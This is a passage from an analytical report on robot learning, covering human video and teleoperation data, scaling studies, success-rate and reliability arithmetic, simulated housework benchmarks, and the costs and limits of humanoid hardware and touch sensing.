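Goldberg estimates that YouTube holds about 35,000 years of video, but he doubts that anyone will recover precise finger movements from it in the foreseeable future. Researchers have since made some progress. The CMU Robotics Institute's *VideoManip Converts Videos of People and Objects Interacting Into Training Data* describes a system that used such videos to train a multi-fingered robot hand for a variety of real tasks. UMIACS, the University of Maryland's computing institute, reports that a robot in a project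 at the university succeeded in 92.5% of attempts on average across four tasks after training on 30 minutes of human demonstrations for each, and in 75% after 15 minutes. These results suggest that software can extract movements good enough for particular tasks, but robots are still far from learning housework in general from YouTube.

Figure has made the largest public commitment to human video. *Project Go-Big* announced in September 2025 that the company was recording people in homes owned by the property firm Brookfield, which has more than 100,000 residential units. Using only this video, Figure's neural network, Helix, learned to walk a robot through cluttered rooms to a place that someone named, such as the refrigerator. But navigation only requires the network to output a direction and speed. The lack of force data in video matters least for tasks like this, so the result is weak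 evidence about whether a robot can learn to grip the same way.

In August 2026, Figure revealed an app that pays people to film household and workplace tasks. According to Figure's *Introducing Index*, people in more than 100 countries had uploaded over 16 million videos and earned $15 million, or about 94 cents a video. The app was taking in 30 minutes of video every second:

0.5 hours × 86,400 seconds = 43,200 hours a day

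This comes to 15.8 million hours a year, slightly more than the GPT-3 figure above. Figure plans a hundredfold increase and has committed more than $1 billion to data and computing over 12 months. If it succeeds, Index will take in 750 million hours in about six months.

The usable amount will be smaller because Figure filters the videos, checks for fraud and removes duplicates, according to The Rundown AI's *Figure bets on up to 100,000 GPUs to scale its humanoid AI*. Even so, Index makes collecting enough hours of video look solvable. The recordings still lack forces and robot commands, and more videos won't supply them.

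Tesla has moved in the same direction. Business Insider reported in August 2025 that the company was shifting from motion-capture suits and teleoperation to cameras that workers wore while doing everyday tasks, and that it expected to collect data faster this way. The switch does not show whether Tesla's robots learned more from video.

### Simulation and robots already at work

Robots can practice a task in simulation any number of times, but simulators don't reliably reproduce the forces of contact. Robots already at work record real contact, and Goldberg considers their data the safest way to close the gap over the next few years. His company, Ambi Robotics, sells machines that sort packages. Over four years, the machines together collected 22 years of data from more than 100 million packages, or just under 7 seconds per package.

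The packages vary, but the task and surroundings hardly change. Goldberg therefore proposes starting with narrow jobs and expanding to similar ones, as Ambi did when it went from sorting packages to stacking them. To make robots reliable enough to sell in the meantime, he would combine learned policies with older engineering methods, such as planning a movement from the geometry of the scene. He has a commercial interest in this approach. Still, Ambi has 22 years of data, far more than the one year he gives for the largest teleoperation dataset.

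Humanoids can't easily follow this path yet. Deepak Pathak, the chief executive of the robotics company Skild, described it to Understanding AI as a chicken-and-egg problem, because customers won't let a robot collect data at work until it is useful, and it needs data to become useful. Figure's deployment at a BMW factory produced only about 1,250 running hours in 11 months, according to Sacra's *Figure AI*, while Index takes in that many hours of video in 42 minutes.

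The more closely a source of data matches the robot, the less of it there is. *GR00T N1* pictures this as a pyramid, with web data and human video at the bottom and real robot data at the top. Even the real robot data is split into what the paper calls "data islands," because robots differ in their joints, sensors and controls.

| Source | Main cost | Main strength | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
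| Teleoperation | A robot and an operator for every hour | The robot's own movements | Usually touch, and variety of places |
| Gloves and hand-held grippers | A person's time and a cheap device | Natural speed, many homes | The robot's arm and its limits |
| Head-camera video | A person's time | Enormous variety | Forces, hidden fingers, robot commands |
| Simulation | Computers and engineers | Unlimited attempts | Realistic contact with soft or slippery objects |
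| Robots at work | Robots good enough to sell | Real commands with real results | Variety of tasks |

Most companies combine several of these, typically with a large amount of cheap data first and a small amount from the robot afterwards.

### Whether more data makes better robots

Researchers measure the benefit of more data by prediction error or task success. *Prediction error* is the difference between the movement a model outputs and the one a person made, in recordings the model has not seen. Researchers can calculate it easily and precisely because they don't need a robot. But a 5-millimeter error that is harmless in mid-air ruins an attempt to put a key in a keyhole, and the prediction error is the same in both cases. Task success is a better measure, but it requires many slow trials, and most studies run few of them.

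The best-known result comes from Generalist, which pretrained a model on 270,000 hours of recordings and was adding 10,000 hours a week by November 2025. Generalist's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* reports that prediction error follows a power law:

L(D) = (D_c / D)^α

L is the prediction error on a task after further training for that task, and D is the number of recorded movements in pretraining. The constants D_c and α depend on the task. If α is 0.1, doubling the data reduces the error by about 7%, and halving the error takes 1,024 times as much data. A power law makes progress predictable, but each further gain takes more data than the last.

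Generalist also tested task success on real robots, with testers who did not know which model they were running. More pretraining raised the average success rate, even with only 5.6 hours of recordings for the specific tasks. The best results, up to 99%, came from combining the full pretraining data with more than 550 hours of task recordings.

Model size mattered too. Models with 1 billion parameters stopped improving as the data grew, while those with 7 billion kept improving. Generalist concluded that data no longer limits robotics, and that the quality and variety of data matter more than its volume. The published evidence for the second conclusion is thin. It compares models pretrained on eight different datasets, but their prediction errors differ by less than 5% on each group of tasks, and it gives no success rates.

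Generalist released its next model, GEN-1, in April 2026 and reports average success rates of 19% without pretraining, 64% with GEN-0 and 99% with GEN-1. These averages match the three tasks for which it published separate figures: servicing robot vacuums, folding boxes and packing phones. The rise from 19% to 64% is good evidence for pretraining because both models have the same design. The rise to 99% is harder to interpret because GEN-1 had nearly twice as much data, but also more computing power, practice by reinforcement learning, and better methods for running the model.

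Other companies have found similar trends. *A Pragmatic VLA Foundation Model* (2026) found that task success kept rising as real-robot data from nine types of robot increased from 3,000 to 20,000 hours. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026) compared models trained on between 12.5% and 100% of about 20,000 hours of recordings from hand-held grippers. More data reduced prediction error, and the amount of data mattered more than model size. With the two smallest amounts, the error fell and then rose, a sign that the model was memorizing its examples. The test did not measure task success.

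*SWAM* (2026) pretrained models on up to about 90,000 hours of video and measured their success on real tasks such as stacking cups and folding a towel. Without pretraining, the robot failed every attempt. However, the models that trained on more video also trained for longer, so the test can't separate the effect of more data from that of more training.

Adding hours can also stop helping, depending on how researchers label the video. *LAPT-Scale* (2026) compared two approaches. In the first, software estimates the movements of the person's hands. In the second, a network compares frames and compresses what changed into a short code, called a *latent action*, and the policy learns to predict these codes before it learns any robot commands. The researchers tested two networks of this kind, kept the robot data the same throughout, and ran 60 real-robot trials for each result:

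| Labels for the human video | No video | 1,000 hours | 3,000 hours | 5,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated hand movements | 55.0% | 58.3% | 75.0% | 55.0% |
| Latent actions from an existing network, DreamDojo | 55.0% | 61.7% | 75.0% | 76.7% |
| Latent actions from the researchers' own network | 55.0% | 63.3% | 80.0% | 85.0% |

With hand-movement labels, the benefit disappeared at 5,000 hours, but results on individual tasks varied widely. Success on the cup task went from 50% to 100% and then to 40% as the hours increased, so some of the drop may be chance. The difference between 80% and 85% is only three trials. The study is stronger evidence that human video can help a real robot than it is for any particular relationship between hours of video and success.

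Mixing data from different types of robot gives conflicting results. *Rethinking Visual-Language-Action Model Scaling* (2026) started with public datasets and then added recordings from other robots. On one test, the success rate fell from 54.7% to 48.8%. On another, it fell to 73.8%, then to 72.1% when the researchers also added simulated data. On real robots, pretraining on any of the mixtures still worked much better than no pretraining.

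*RotVLA* (2026) found the opposite on simulated tasks. Success rose as the researchers added more robot datasets, and rose again when they added human video. This may be partly because RotVLA converts movements into latent actions, whereas the other study described them by how the gripper moves. Using a common format for very different bodies could matter as much as the number of bodies in the data.

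Variety in robot bodies seems to help more clearly with movement that involves little handling of objects. Ai, Dai and colleagues (2025) trained one policy on about 1,000 simulated robots with two, four or six legs, and it controlled real robots without further training.

The result most relevant to OpenAI comes from *ScaleVLA* (2026), which built robot policies on general models with 2 billion to 552 billion parameters. With only five demonstrations per task, success on one set of simulated tasks rose from 39.4% with the smallest model to 77.4% with the largest. The difference generally narrowed with more demonstrations. A company with a very large general model may therefore need less robot data for a new task, at least in simulation, although long tasks still benefited from more demonstrations.

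### OpenAI's data-collection facilities

OpenAI has been making its own robot data. An undated job posting, *Operations Program Manager*, was still online in early September 2026. It seeks someone to run the daily work of OpenAI's "data collection facilities" in San Francisco. The manager would keep workstations and operators ready, find bottlenecks, and track throughput, downtime, operator productivity and data quality. The salary is $177,000 to $251,000. A March 2026 posting for a more senior job, *Operations Manager, Data Acquisition*, mentions robotic stations, a "large managed workforce" hired through an outside partner, and expansion to more sites.

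These duties involve running something like a factory that produces recordings. The postings are good evidence that OpenAI considered robot data worth a permanent operation. They don't include the number of robots or hours, or show that the data has improved any model.

Press reports give a rough idea of how much data OpenAI collects. Grandview Independent's *OpenAI signs lease at Richmond's Portside Commerce Center* cites a January 2026 Business Insider investigation, which described about 100 data collectors working in three shifts, using teleoperation to teach robot arms household tasks. OpenAI's lab had more than quadrupled in size since early 2025. If each collector recorded for eight hours a day, 250 days a year, the lab would produce 200,000 hours of data a year. The real figure must be lower, since people take breaks and rearrange objects between attempts. In late 2025, Generalist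 was collecting data at more than twice the 200,000-hour rate.

OpenAI told employees in December 2025 that it planned a second lab in Richmond, California. In March 2026, it leased a roughly 200,000-square-foot warehouse there. The lease doesn't state a purpose, so it's unclear whether the warehouse is the second lab.

The operation's future became less certain in November, when OpenAI disbanded its stand-alone robotics team. Shao (2026) reports in *OpenAI disbands its robotics team* that the robotics researchers joined the main research team, while the applied robotics and hardware staff moved to the division that builds products. OpenAI said it remained committed to robots and had made the change because its general models could now control them directly. The main question for the San Francisco lab is now how much robot data those models need. Its 100 operators could cover many tasks if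 a few demonstrations per task are enough, as in the simulated *ScaleVLA* tests, but they would take at least 75 years to collect 15 million hours of data if OpenAI needs that much.

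## How often robots succeed, and for how long

More training data is useful only if it makes robots fail less often. A working robot has to repeat the same movements hundreds of times a day. The best robot brains now succeed at some short tasks nearly every time, but they still fail slightly more than half the time on long household jobs.

A buyer can't tell from the success rate how much help the robot needs. The *human intervention rate* is the number of times a person steps in, per attempt or per hour. The *mean time between failures* is the robot's running time divided by its number of failures. Suppose a robot makes 1,000 attempts at sorting parts in 10 hours. It drops 20 parts and doesn't recover them, and a person rescues another 30. If the tester counts the rescued parts as successes, the success rate is 98% and the mean time between failures is 30 minutes. If the tester counts them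 as failures, the figures are 95% and 12 minutes. The intervention rate is 3 an hour either way.

### What counts as a success

On a longer task, the success rate also depends on how much of the task the tester requires the robot to finish, so a company could truthfully quote very different figures for the same robot. RoboDojo, on which π0.5 failed nearly every simulated attempt, also has tasks for real robots. According to *PRM-as-a-Judge 1.5* (2026), π0.5 got at least a quarter of the way through these tasks in 85% of attempts, halfway in 61%, and three quarters of the way in 39%. It finished them in 17%.

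Even a yes-or-no test needs a cutoff. *SPECOLA* (2026) describes two attempts in which a simulated robot left a pudding just inside a basket, away from the middle. The test software passed one by 0.056 millimeters and failed the other by 14.9 millimeters. A person would probably have judged both the same way.

### The Mercedes-Benz trial

Parada's *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) announced Google DeepMind's newest action model on 10 November. The company had tested it on working car production lines with Mercedes-Benz and Apptronik, maker of the humanoid Apollo 2. The trials took place at plants in Kecskemét, Hungary, and Sindelfingen, Germany, according to Gasgoo's *Google Upgrades Robot “Brain,” Mercedes-Benz Plant Tests Achieve 96% Success Rate* (2026), which describes the project as a proof of concept.

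The robot's job was kitting, which means gathering parts for the workers who will fit them. It took loose metal brackets out of bulk bins in the order the line needed them and put them in the matching containers. It succeeded 96% of the time.

Google did not disclose how many trials it ran, how long the task took or how fast the line moved, 凤凰网科技 reports. The article describes the robot as working autonomously, but neither it nor Gasgoo defines an attempt or states whether anyone stood by to help.

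The definition of an attempt matters a great deal. Suppose a kit contains ten brackets. If an attempt is one bracket, the robot fills a whole kit without a mistake only about 66% of the time. If an attempt is a whole kit, the robot handles each bracket correctly about 99.6% of the time, with a tenth of the error rate per bracket in the first case.

A success rate is also more certain when it comes from more trials. If a robot succeeded in 24 of 25 attempts, its true rate could plausibly be from about 80% to 99%, whereas 960 successes in 1,000 attempts would probably put it between 95% and 97%.

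The score is high compared with Google's earlier tests. In July, an Apollo running Gemini Robotics 2 picked up objects with 68.4% accuracy from a table, 76.3% from a shelf and 45.7% from the floor, according to Humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control*. The newer model probably accounts for some of the difference. The factory task was also narrower, since the robot always did the same thing with one kind of part.

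Google reports that success rates on more than 200 tasks were 30% to 100% higher than the earlier model's. 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026) notes that these are relative gains, so a rise from 20% to 40% would count as 100%. The article, whose title gives a 96% success rate in a Mercedes workshop test, also quotes a reader's comment that on an assembly line, the 4% that fail are what matter.

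### What 96% means over a shift

If every attempt has the same chance p of success and the attempts don't affect one another, the chance of n successes in a row is

pⁿ

If attempts are independent, a robot that succeeds 96% of the time has about a 66% chance of succeeding ten times in a row and a 13% chance of succeeding fifty times in a row. For a 90% chance of fifty in a row, it needs a success rate of about 99.8% per attempt (0.9^(1/50)).

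Google hasn't published the robot's speed, so assume it handles one bracket every 30 seconds. In eight hours of running time, it would make 960 attempts:

| Success rate per attempt | Fifty in a row | Failures in 960 attempts | Average time between failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 96% | 13% | 38 | 12.5 minutes |
| 99% | 61% | 10 | 50 minutes |
| 99.8% | 90% | 2 | 4.2 hours |
| 99.99% | 99.5% | 0.1 | 83 hours |

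If a person needs two minutes to fix each failure, a robot that succeeds 96% of the time needs 77 minutes of help per shift. One worker could look after about six such robots, as long as no two needed help at once. At 99.8%, each robot would need only about four minutes of help per shift, so one worker could look after many more.

Real failures are rarely independent. If a robot always fails on one of 25 equally common types of bracket and never on the others, its success rate is also 96%. That robot would be much easier to use than one that fails at random, because a person could handle the one difficult type. Failures can also bunch together, for instance when a bin is almost empty and the last few brackets lie flat against the bottom.

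### Noticing and repairing errors

A robot that drops a bracket can pick it up again. Let d be the chance that it notices a failure and r the chance that its repair works. The success rate after repairs is then

p + (1 − p)·d·r

If a robot succeeds on 96% of first attempts, notices 90% of its failures and repairs 90% of those it notices, its overall success rate is 99.2%. Its chance of fifty successes in a row rises from 13% without repairs to 68% with them. To reach a 99.8% success rate, it would have to notice and repair about 95% of its failures. Improving repairs may be easier than making every first attempt perfect.

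Detecting a failure matters most when it isn't obvious. A dropped bracket briefly delays the line, but a wrong bracket placed in the right container can end up in a car. Hansen and Xu explain that Google's planner ER 2 can catch a spill while it is happening because it checks video, whereas the previous version used still images. Some errors, such as spilled coffee, can't be undone.

Recovering from errors has been difficult in practice. In *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks*, Larchenko, Zarin and colleagues (2026) describe their entry in the BEHAVIOR Challenge, an annual contest in simulated housework. Many of their robot's attempts ended after one failed grasp, even though the robot could have tried again. The demonstrations used to train it contained almost no recoveries.

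In a task that involved turning on a radio, success rose from about 50% to between 60% and 75% after researchers added recorded recoveries that started from the policy's own failures. The average score for setting up a coffee station rose from 0.267 to 0.367 after they added 70 corrections by human operators, but that difference is small enough to be chance.

Larchenko and colleagues also had one of OpenAI's general models, GPT-6.1 Sol, monitor the camera feeds. When the robot got stuck, Sol triggered a rescue by GPT-6 Astra, which could last up to 30 seconds and happen at most three times per attempt. They found no gain they could attribute to the rescues. On two tasks that required attaching parts to each other, the robot scored zero in all eight attempts, because after each rescue control returned to a policy that could not do the precise step.

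In a separate exploratory test, however, they turned individual failures into short recovery tasks with a clear goal, such as grasping or releasing a particular object. Astra solved every one they tried. So a general model can often carry out a repair once someone has defined it. Making a repair in the middle of a job is harder, because the robot must also recognize the problem in time and continue from wherever the repair leaves it.

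### A hundred simulated household tasks

The BEHAVIOR Challenge is a better test of varied work than one factory job. Stanford, which hosts the contest, says the 2026 edition had 100 tasks in seven simulated homes, with 1,950 hours of human demonstrations for training. The tasks range from turning on a radio to cooking a meal. The robot has two arms and a wheeled base, so it doesn't have to walk.

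People operating the simulated robot took just under six minutes per task on average, and the organizers gave each entry one and a half times as long. They ran the top entries from 20 undisclosed starting situations per task, or 2,000 attempts in all. An attempt is a full success if every goal condition holds at the end. Otherwise the robot gets credit for the share of conditions it met.

He, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *WAM is capable in BEHAVIOR-1K*, give the official results alongside those of the 2025 winner, Robot Learning Collective:

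| Entry | Tasks | Full success | Average score with partial credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot Learning Collective, first in 2025 | 50 | 12.4% | 0.260 |
| The North Star, first in 2026 | 100 | 48.2% | 0.683 |
| IF1001 (He and colleagues), second | 100 | 41.2% | 0.615 |
| Cyber, third | 100 | 39.6% | 0.596 |

The best full-success rate nearly quadrupled in a year, even though the time limit became stricter. The new tasks don't seem to explain the increase, because He and colleagues' system succeeded 38.1% of the time on the 50 tasks from 2025 in its developers' own tests. The North Star also competed in 2025, as a Huawei team, and came fourth with 7.6%, according to Robot Learning Collective's *winning behavior 1k challenge*.

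The undisclosed starting situations matter because developers can tune a system to the public ones. *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026) reports 45.4% full success for a system called A²-MEAS on the public situations. An entry with that name got 32.0% in the official test. The system from He and colleagues scored almost the same on both.

Even so, the contest leaves out much of what makes real homes hard. *Task adaptation of Vision-Language-Action model* (2025), which describes the 2025 winner, notes that the required steps stayed mostly the same as in the demonstrations. The contest did not test entirely new tasks or unfamiliar kinds of objects. In 2026, teams again had 200 demonstrations of every task, so 48% probably overstates how well a robot would do in an unfamiliar home on a task nobody has demonstrated.

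Performance also varied widely around the average. Larchenko and colleagues' learned policy scored at least 0.75 on 13 of the 100 tasks and zero on eight. When they counted only the best result that any version of their system had achieved from each starting situation, the success rate was 79.5%. They call this an optimistic upper bound, since the best of many runs may owe something to luck. But it suggests that many of the system's failures were on jobs it could sometimes do, where a second attempt should help.

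General models can do well in this contest if given enough time. He et al. describe a test in which GPT-6 Astra completed 37% of the 100 tasks, with one attempt at each. Each task took more than 400 minutes on average, including preparation.

### From one laboratory to many

Changing the tasks can affect a robot's score more than changing its brain. *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* reports that Astra succeeded in 49 of 50 attempts at ten simulated tasks on a test called RoboLab, while π0.5 succeeded in 18 of 50. The tasks involved placing objects, stacking blocks and turning mugs upright. *An Unexpected Robot Policy* (2026) reports that Astra succeeded only 22.5% of the time on RoboDojo.

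That was still about 3 percentage points better than the best public policy on RoboDojo, and well above the 14.9% that *XPolicyLab* (2026) lists for the leader in early August. But Astra's results varied widely between tasks. It succeeded in 60% of attempts at pushing a T-shaped block into place, while no public policy reached 1%. It always failed at another task, on which the best policy succeeded 90% of the time. Because results vary so much between tasks, the average is a poor guide to how well a robot would do any particular job.

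Scores on real robots are also moderate. The RoboChallenge Table30 test has 30 tasks on four types of robot, and one of its rankings requires a single policy to handle all the tasks on each type. *Qwen-RobotManip Technical Report* (2026) reports a 45% success rate in that ranking in June, compared with 37% for the next policy it discusses.

When a test uses a fixed set of tasks, developers may be tempted to train for them. *RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and Lee, 2025) proposed letting many laboratories choose their own tasks and surroundings instead. Evaluators at seven academic institutions ranked seven policies by making more than 600 pairwise comparisons on the same type of robot. Atreya and colleagues found that this method ranked policies more accurately than conventional tests at a single site. But a ranking can't show whether a robot is reliable enough to use, because the top-ranked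 policy may still fail most of the time.

The most informative tests for household use would be in real homes that are new to the robot. Physical Intelligence's tests in new homes covered only part of reliability: instruction-following and endurance. Companies rarely publish how often a person had to step in during such trials, or how long the robot ran between failures.

### Why attempts fail

Some studies have changed a robot's brain but kept the same body. *Cracking Mobile Manipulation* (2026) did this with five BEHAVIOR tasks, such as picking up trash and making microwave popcorn. Each system had 100 attempts from the same starting situations. π0.5 alone succeeded 7 times, an earlier system that put a planning agent in charge of learned policies 14 times, and the researchers' own system of that kind 37 times.

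Larchenko and colleagues found an even larger difference on 14 tasks that were hard for their learned policy. The policy scored 0.108 on average, and Astra scored 0.639. They had chosen some of these tasks because Astra did better on them in earlier trials, so the comparison overstates its general advantage. Astra was also about 17 times slower than real time. But the simulated robot could evidently do much of what the policy failed to do.

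The causes of failures within the brain are harder to tell apart. Perception was clearly one cause in Larchenko and colleagues' early tests with Astra. The gripper missed objects by centimeters when their software estimated positions from the camera image alone, and exact depth readings fixed this. Movement was another cause, since the robot fell over on long drives until they limited its speed to 0.2 meters per second. In their experience, such changes to Astra's tools mattered more than the wording of its instructions.

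Losing track of progress through a task seems to matter less than poor handling of objects, at least in He and colleagues' system. The same view of a kitchen can call for different actions early and late in a task, so they trained a network to estimate how far the robot had got. This raised the full success rate to 26.9%, from 25.2% when the system relied on elapsed time. The rate reached 38.1% after they chose the best available settings for each task and added specialized training for picking, placing, opening and closing. They did not test these two changes separately, so the gain from better handling alone is uncertain.

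These studies support the view that the brain is a limit, but they can't show that the body is good enough. Simulated motors don't wear out, and the depth readings in Larchenko and colleagues' test were accurate to about a thousandth of a millimeter, while a real depth camera can be off by centimeters. *Body and Soul* (2026) sorted 193 failures of the policy Xiaomi-Robotics-1 into categories, but those failures also happened in simulation, so none of them could have been caused by a snapped cable.

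Google's results on real robots give some evidence that better software can make existing hardware perform better. 智东西 reports that with Gemini Robotics 2.5, the success rate rose from 0% to 93% for closing a toolbox lid, from 29% to 75% for taking down a hanging mug, and from 0% to 52% for sweeping rubbish into a dustpan. If Google tested both models on the same robots, as seems likely, the hardware was already good enough to close the lid.

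Other failures could come from either the brain or the body. In the July tests, an Apollo with dexterous hands succeeded in 92% of attempts to unscrew a light bulb but only 36% of attempts to screw one in. The hand could hold and turn a bulb, so the harder part was probably lining up the thread. Either a better policy or fingertips that sense when the thread catches might solve that.

Hardware faults are the hardest to measure because a short test ends before much has worn out. A finger that breaks once every 200 hours would probably survive a day of trials, but if the robot worked two shifts a day, the finger would break and stop it about every two weeks.

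## How much of the difficulty lies in the body

Existing humanoid bodies are good enough for walking, and for many tasks when a person operates them by remote control, but their hands are further behind. No company has yet shown a robot hand that has human-like skill and also lasts for years of work, and software can't repair a finger that breaks every two weeks. Tesla, which is trying to mass-produce a humanoid called Optimus, names the hand as its main hardware problem.

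### Torque, heat and yielding on contact

An electric motor spins fast with little torque, but a robot's joint has to move slowly with a lot of it, so an actuator has gears between the motor and the joint. A gear ratio of N makes the joint turn N times more slowly than the motor and, ignoring friction, with N times the torque. RoboticsTomorrow's *Joint actuators* (2025) points out that each degree of freedom needs its own actuator. A humanoid's designers therefore face the same trade-offs dozens of times.

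Suppose a robot holds the full mug straight out in front of it. The mug weighs 0.4 kilograms and the arm 4 kilograms, spread evenly over 0.6 meters. The shoulder needs a torque of

(0.4 × 0.6 + 4 × 0.3) × 9.8 ≈ 14 newton-meters

The mug accounts for only about 2.4 of these. The rest goes into holding up the arm, including the motors in the elbow and wrist. A stronger elbow motor is usually heavier, so it needs a stronger shoulder, which puts more load on the waist and legs.

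Heat limits how long the robot can hold the mug. A motor's torque is roughly proportional to its current I, and the heat in its windings, which have resistance R, is

heat = I²R

With a gear ratio of 100, the shoulder motor has to supply 0.14 newton-meters. With a ratio of 10, the same motor has to supply 1.4 newton-meters, which takes ten times the current and produces a hundred times the heat. Holding the mug in place does no mechanical work, so all the electricity the motor uses turns into heat. If the motor gets too hot, the robot has to lower its arm.

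A high gear ratio makes an arm harder to push and makes it hit harder, because the inertia that the motor adds to the joint grows with the square of the ratio. If the motor's spinning part has an inertia of 0.0001 kilogram-square-meters, it adds 0.01 to the joint at a ratio of 10 and 1.0 at a ratio of 100. The arm's own inertia is 0.48. At the higher ratio, the total is about three times that, so the arm resists a push about three times as much and hits a person or a cupboard door with about three times the energy at the same speed. Friction in the gears can also keep the joint from yielding at all.

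With a torque sensor, software can make a stiff joint give way when something pushes on it, but the software can respond only after contact.

Most of today's humanoids use electric motors. Electro-hydraulic actuators, which use pressurized fluid, produce the most torque, according to the Bank of America Institute (2025).

### Gears, screws and magnets

Actuators are also the most expensive part of the body. Humanoid.guide, relying on Forbes, attributes to the consulting firm McKinsey an estimate that they can make up 40 to 60 percent of the *bill of materials*, the total cost of a robot's parts. The original is McKinsey's *Turning humanoid supply chain constraints into billion-dollar wins*, which gives the same range and breaks down the rest:

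| Part of the robot | Share of the cost of parts |
|---|---|
| Actuators | 40–60% |
| Sensors | 10–20% |
| Computers and control electronics | 10–15% |
| Frame and other structure | 5–10% |
| Batteries | 5–10% |

The robot maker Humanoid's *BOM Costs* quotes a somewhat different estimate by the research firm Interact Analysis. Joint actuators account for over 30% of the cost in high-end humanoids and over 50% in simpler ones that lack dexterous hands or advanced sensors. The two estimates may count hands differently.

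humanoid.guide's *The Humanoid Actuation Report* (2026) carries the slogan "The AI is not the bottleneck. The joint is." The page sells a 249-page report on joints, and the cost share it cites doesn't support the slogan. A bill of materials counts what goes into each robot. Software can take years to develop and then cost almost nothing to copy, so it hardly appears there at all.

Humanoid hardware is still far from cheap. McKinsey puts the parts for a typical humanoid at $30,000 to $150,000 and says companies widely cite a long-term target of under $20,000. Optimus has 28 actuators in its body and 50 more in its latest hands. If actuators made up the same share of the cost of a $20,000 robot, Tesla could spend only about $100 to $155 on each.

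Some of the parts are easy to buy. Makers of electric cars and consumer electronics already use ordinary motors, bearings, cameras and battery cells in huge numbers. McKinsey expects shortages in more specialized parts:

- *Harmonic drives* are compact gearboxes with a thin, flexible toothed ring inside a rigid one. If the flexible ring has 200 teeth and the rigid one 202, each turn of the motor shifts one against the other by two teeth, for a gear ratio of 100. A few companies make most of them, and new production lines need special tools and long testing.
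- *Planetary roller screws* convert rotation into a straight push, with threaded rollers that spread the load. They have even fewer makers and long delivery times.
- *Permanent magnets* give motors their strength for their size. China has about 69% of the world's rare-earth mining and 90% of magnet processing. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, has said that magnet supply affected Optimus production.
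- *Force and touch sensors* get little help from the car industry. Each six-axis force sensor needs careful calibration, and touch sensors come mostly from startups, with no standard design.

Suppliers won't invest in large production lines until robot companies order more parts, and the robots will remain too expensive to sell in large numbers until suppliers do. That is a serious obstacle, but mostly one of money and time, since engineers already know how to make harmonic drives. Touch sensing is different, because engineers haven't settled what a good robot fingertip should measure.

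### Batteries and falls

Batteries limit how long a robot can work more than what it can do. In 2022, Tesla gave its Optimus prototype a 2.3 kilowatt-hour battery and estimated that the robot would use about 500 watts when walking briskly. At that rate, a full charge would last 4.6 hours. A second battery would double that, but the legs would have to carry it. A factory can swap batteries or buy extra robots, so battery life is mainly a question of cost.

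The roboticist Rodney Brooks, in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, advises people to stay at least 3 meters away from a full-size humanoid that is walking, because a fall could injure them. Its motors put a lot of energy into keeping it balanced, and if it falls anyway, its legs can swing hard into whatever is nearby.

Small humanoids can give a false sense of safety. Doubling every dimension of a robot multiplies its mass by eight, and Brooks says that balancing it takes at least eight times the energy. A fall releases 16 times the energy, because the center of mass also drops twice as far. A 70-kilogram robot whose center of mass falls 0.9 meters releases about 620 joules, while an exact half-size copy releases about 39.

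A reader who appears to work for the robot maker Agility Robotics replied that factories can keep humanoids in separate work areas, as they do with other industrial robots. The reader added that older versions of Agility's robot Digit had fiberglass springs in the legs, and that software now makes the motors act like those springs. Better control can therefore replace some hardware, but it can't keep a robot upright when the power fails.

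### Brooks's argument about touch

Brooks, who cofounded the Roomba maker iRobot, published his essay in late September 2025. His current company makes wheeled warehouse robots, so he has a commercial interest in his argument, though it doesn't depend on that interest.

Machine learning succeeded in speech recognition, image labeling and chatbots by training on enormous datasets, but in each case engineers already had a way to record the relevant signal and put it into a useful form. Speech systems, for example, cut sound into frames of about 25 milliseconds and split it into frequency bands. These methods grew out of telephone engineering, which had established what a listener needs in order to understand speech. Touch has no such tradition, and nobody has a standard way to record what a hand feels, store it, or play it back to another person.

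Brooks argues that human skill depends on this missing signal. The hairless skin of a hand contains about 17,000 touch receptors, about 1,000 of them in each fingertip. Some respond to gentle pressure and others to the tiny vibrations of an object that is starting to slip, which the robot with the mug needs to detect. In a video from Roland Johansson's laboratory in Sweden, a person takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. With her fingertips numbed, she fumbles repeatedly and takes about four times as long.

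Brooks concludes that Figure and Tesla, which were turning to videos of people at work, were collecting the wrong data. He expects humanoids with even minimal dexterity to take more than ten years to become profitable.

Even a perfect artificial fingertip would solve only part of the problem Brooks describes, because the robot's brain would still need recordings of touch as training data. Brooks also doubts that a policy should simply turn the latest sensor readings into an action, since people seem to follow a plan and use touch to adjust it.

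### Skill without a sense of touch

Several readers disagreed with Brooks. One pointed to a woman who was born without a sense of touch and has a job. Brooks answered that her dexterity is very different from that of people who can feel, and that nobody without touch could reach into a bag and pick out the right object without looking. Another reader argued that a machine could learn to do the same tasks using other signals, such as infrared or ultrasound. Brooks accepted this and said he was arguing only that ordinary cameras would not be enough.

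A third reader compared touch with language, which chatbots mastered without experience of the things words refer to, though skeptics had long said this was impossible. The comparison is a fair reason for caution about calling touch indispensable. But the reader also noted that chatbots had the whole internet to learn from, and that no comparable record of skilled movement exists.

Later experiments have weakened Brooks's conclusion. He had relied on his colleague Benjie Holson's list of what robots that learn from teleoperation lack: force feedback at the wrists, fine control of the fingers, any sense of touch, and precision better than 1 to 3 centimeters. But the Physical Intelligence robots that later surprised Holson inserted keys into locks without force sensing, a task that requires precision better than a centimeter.

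These robots may have some information about force even without sensors for it. The gap between a finger's target position and its actual position produces the grip, so it also roughly indicates how hard the finger is pressing. A policy given both the targets and the joint angles could in principle learn to use this gap. Gear friction makes the estimate less accurate, especially in small fingers with high gear ratios.

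Cameras seem to substitute best for touch when the result of contact is visible. They are less useful when the hand hides the object or the important event is small. GPT-6 Astra's failures with the plug and the trouble Google's robot had screwing in a light bulb are consistent with a narrower version of Brooks's claim, that robots can learn a good deal of skill from cameras but still need touch for work they can't see. Neither case proves that a lack of touch caused the problem.

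Tesla seems to have reached a similar view. Citing The Information, Tangermann (2026) reports in *Tesla Reportedly Can't Get the Hands to Work on Its Optimus Robot* that the company is developing a replaceable "sensing glove" for Optimus's hands.

### Musk on the hand and the factory

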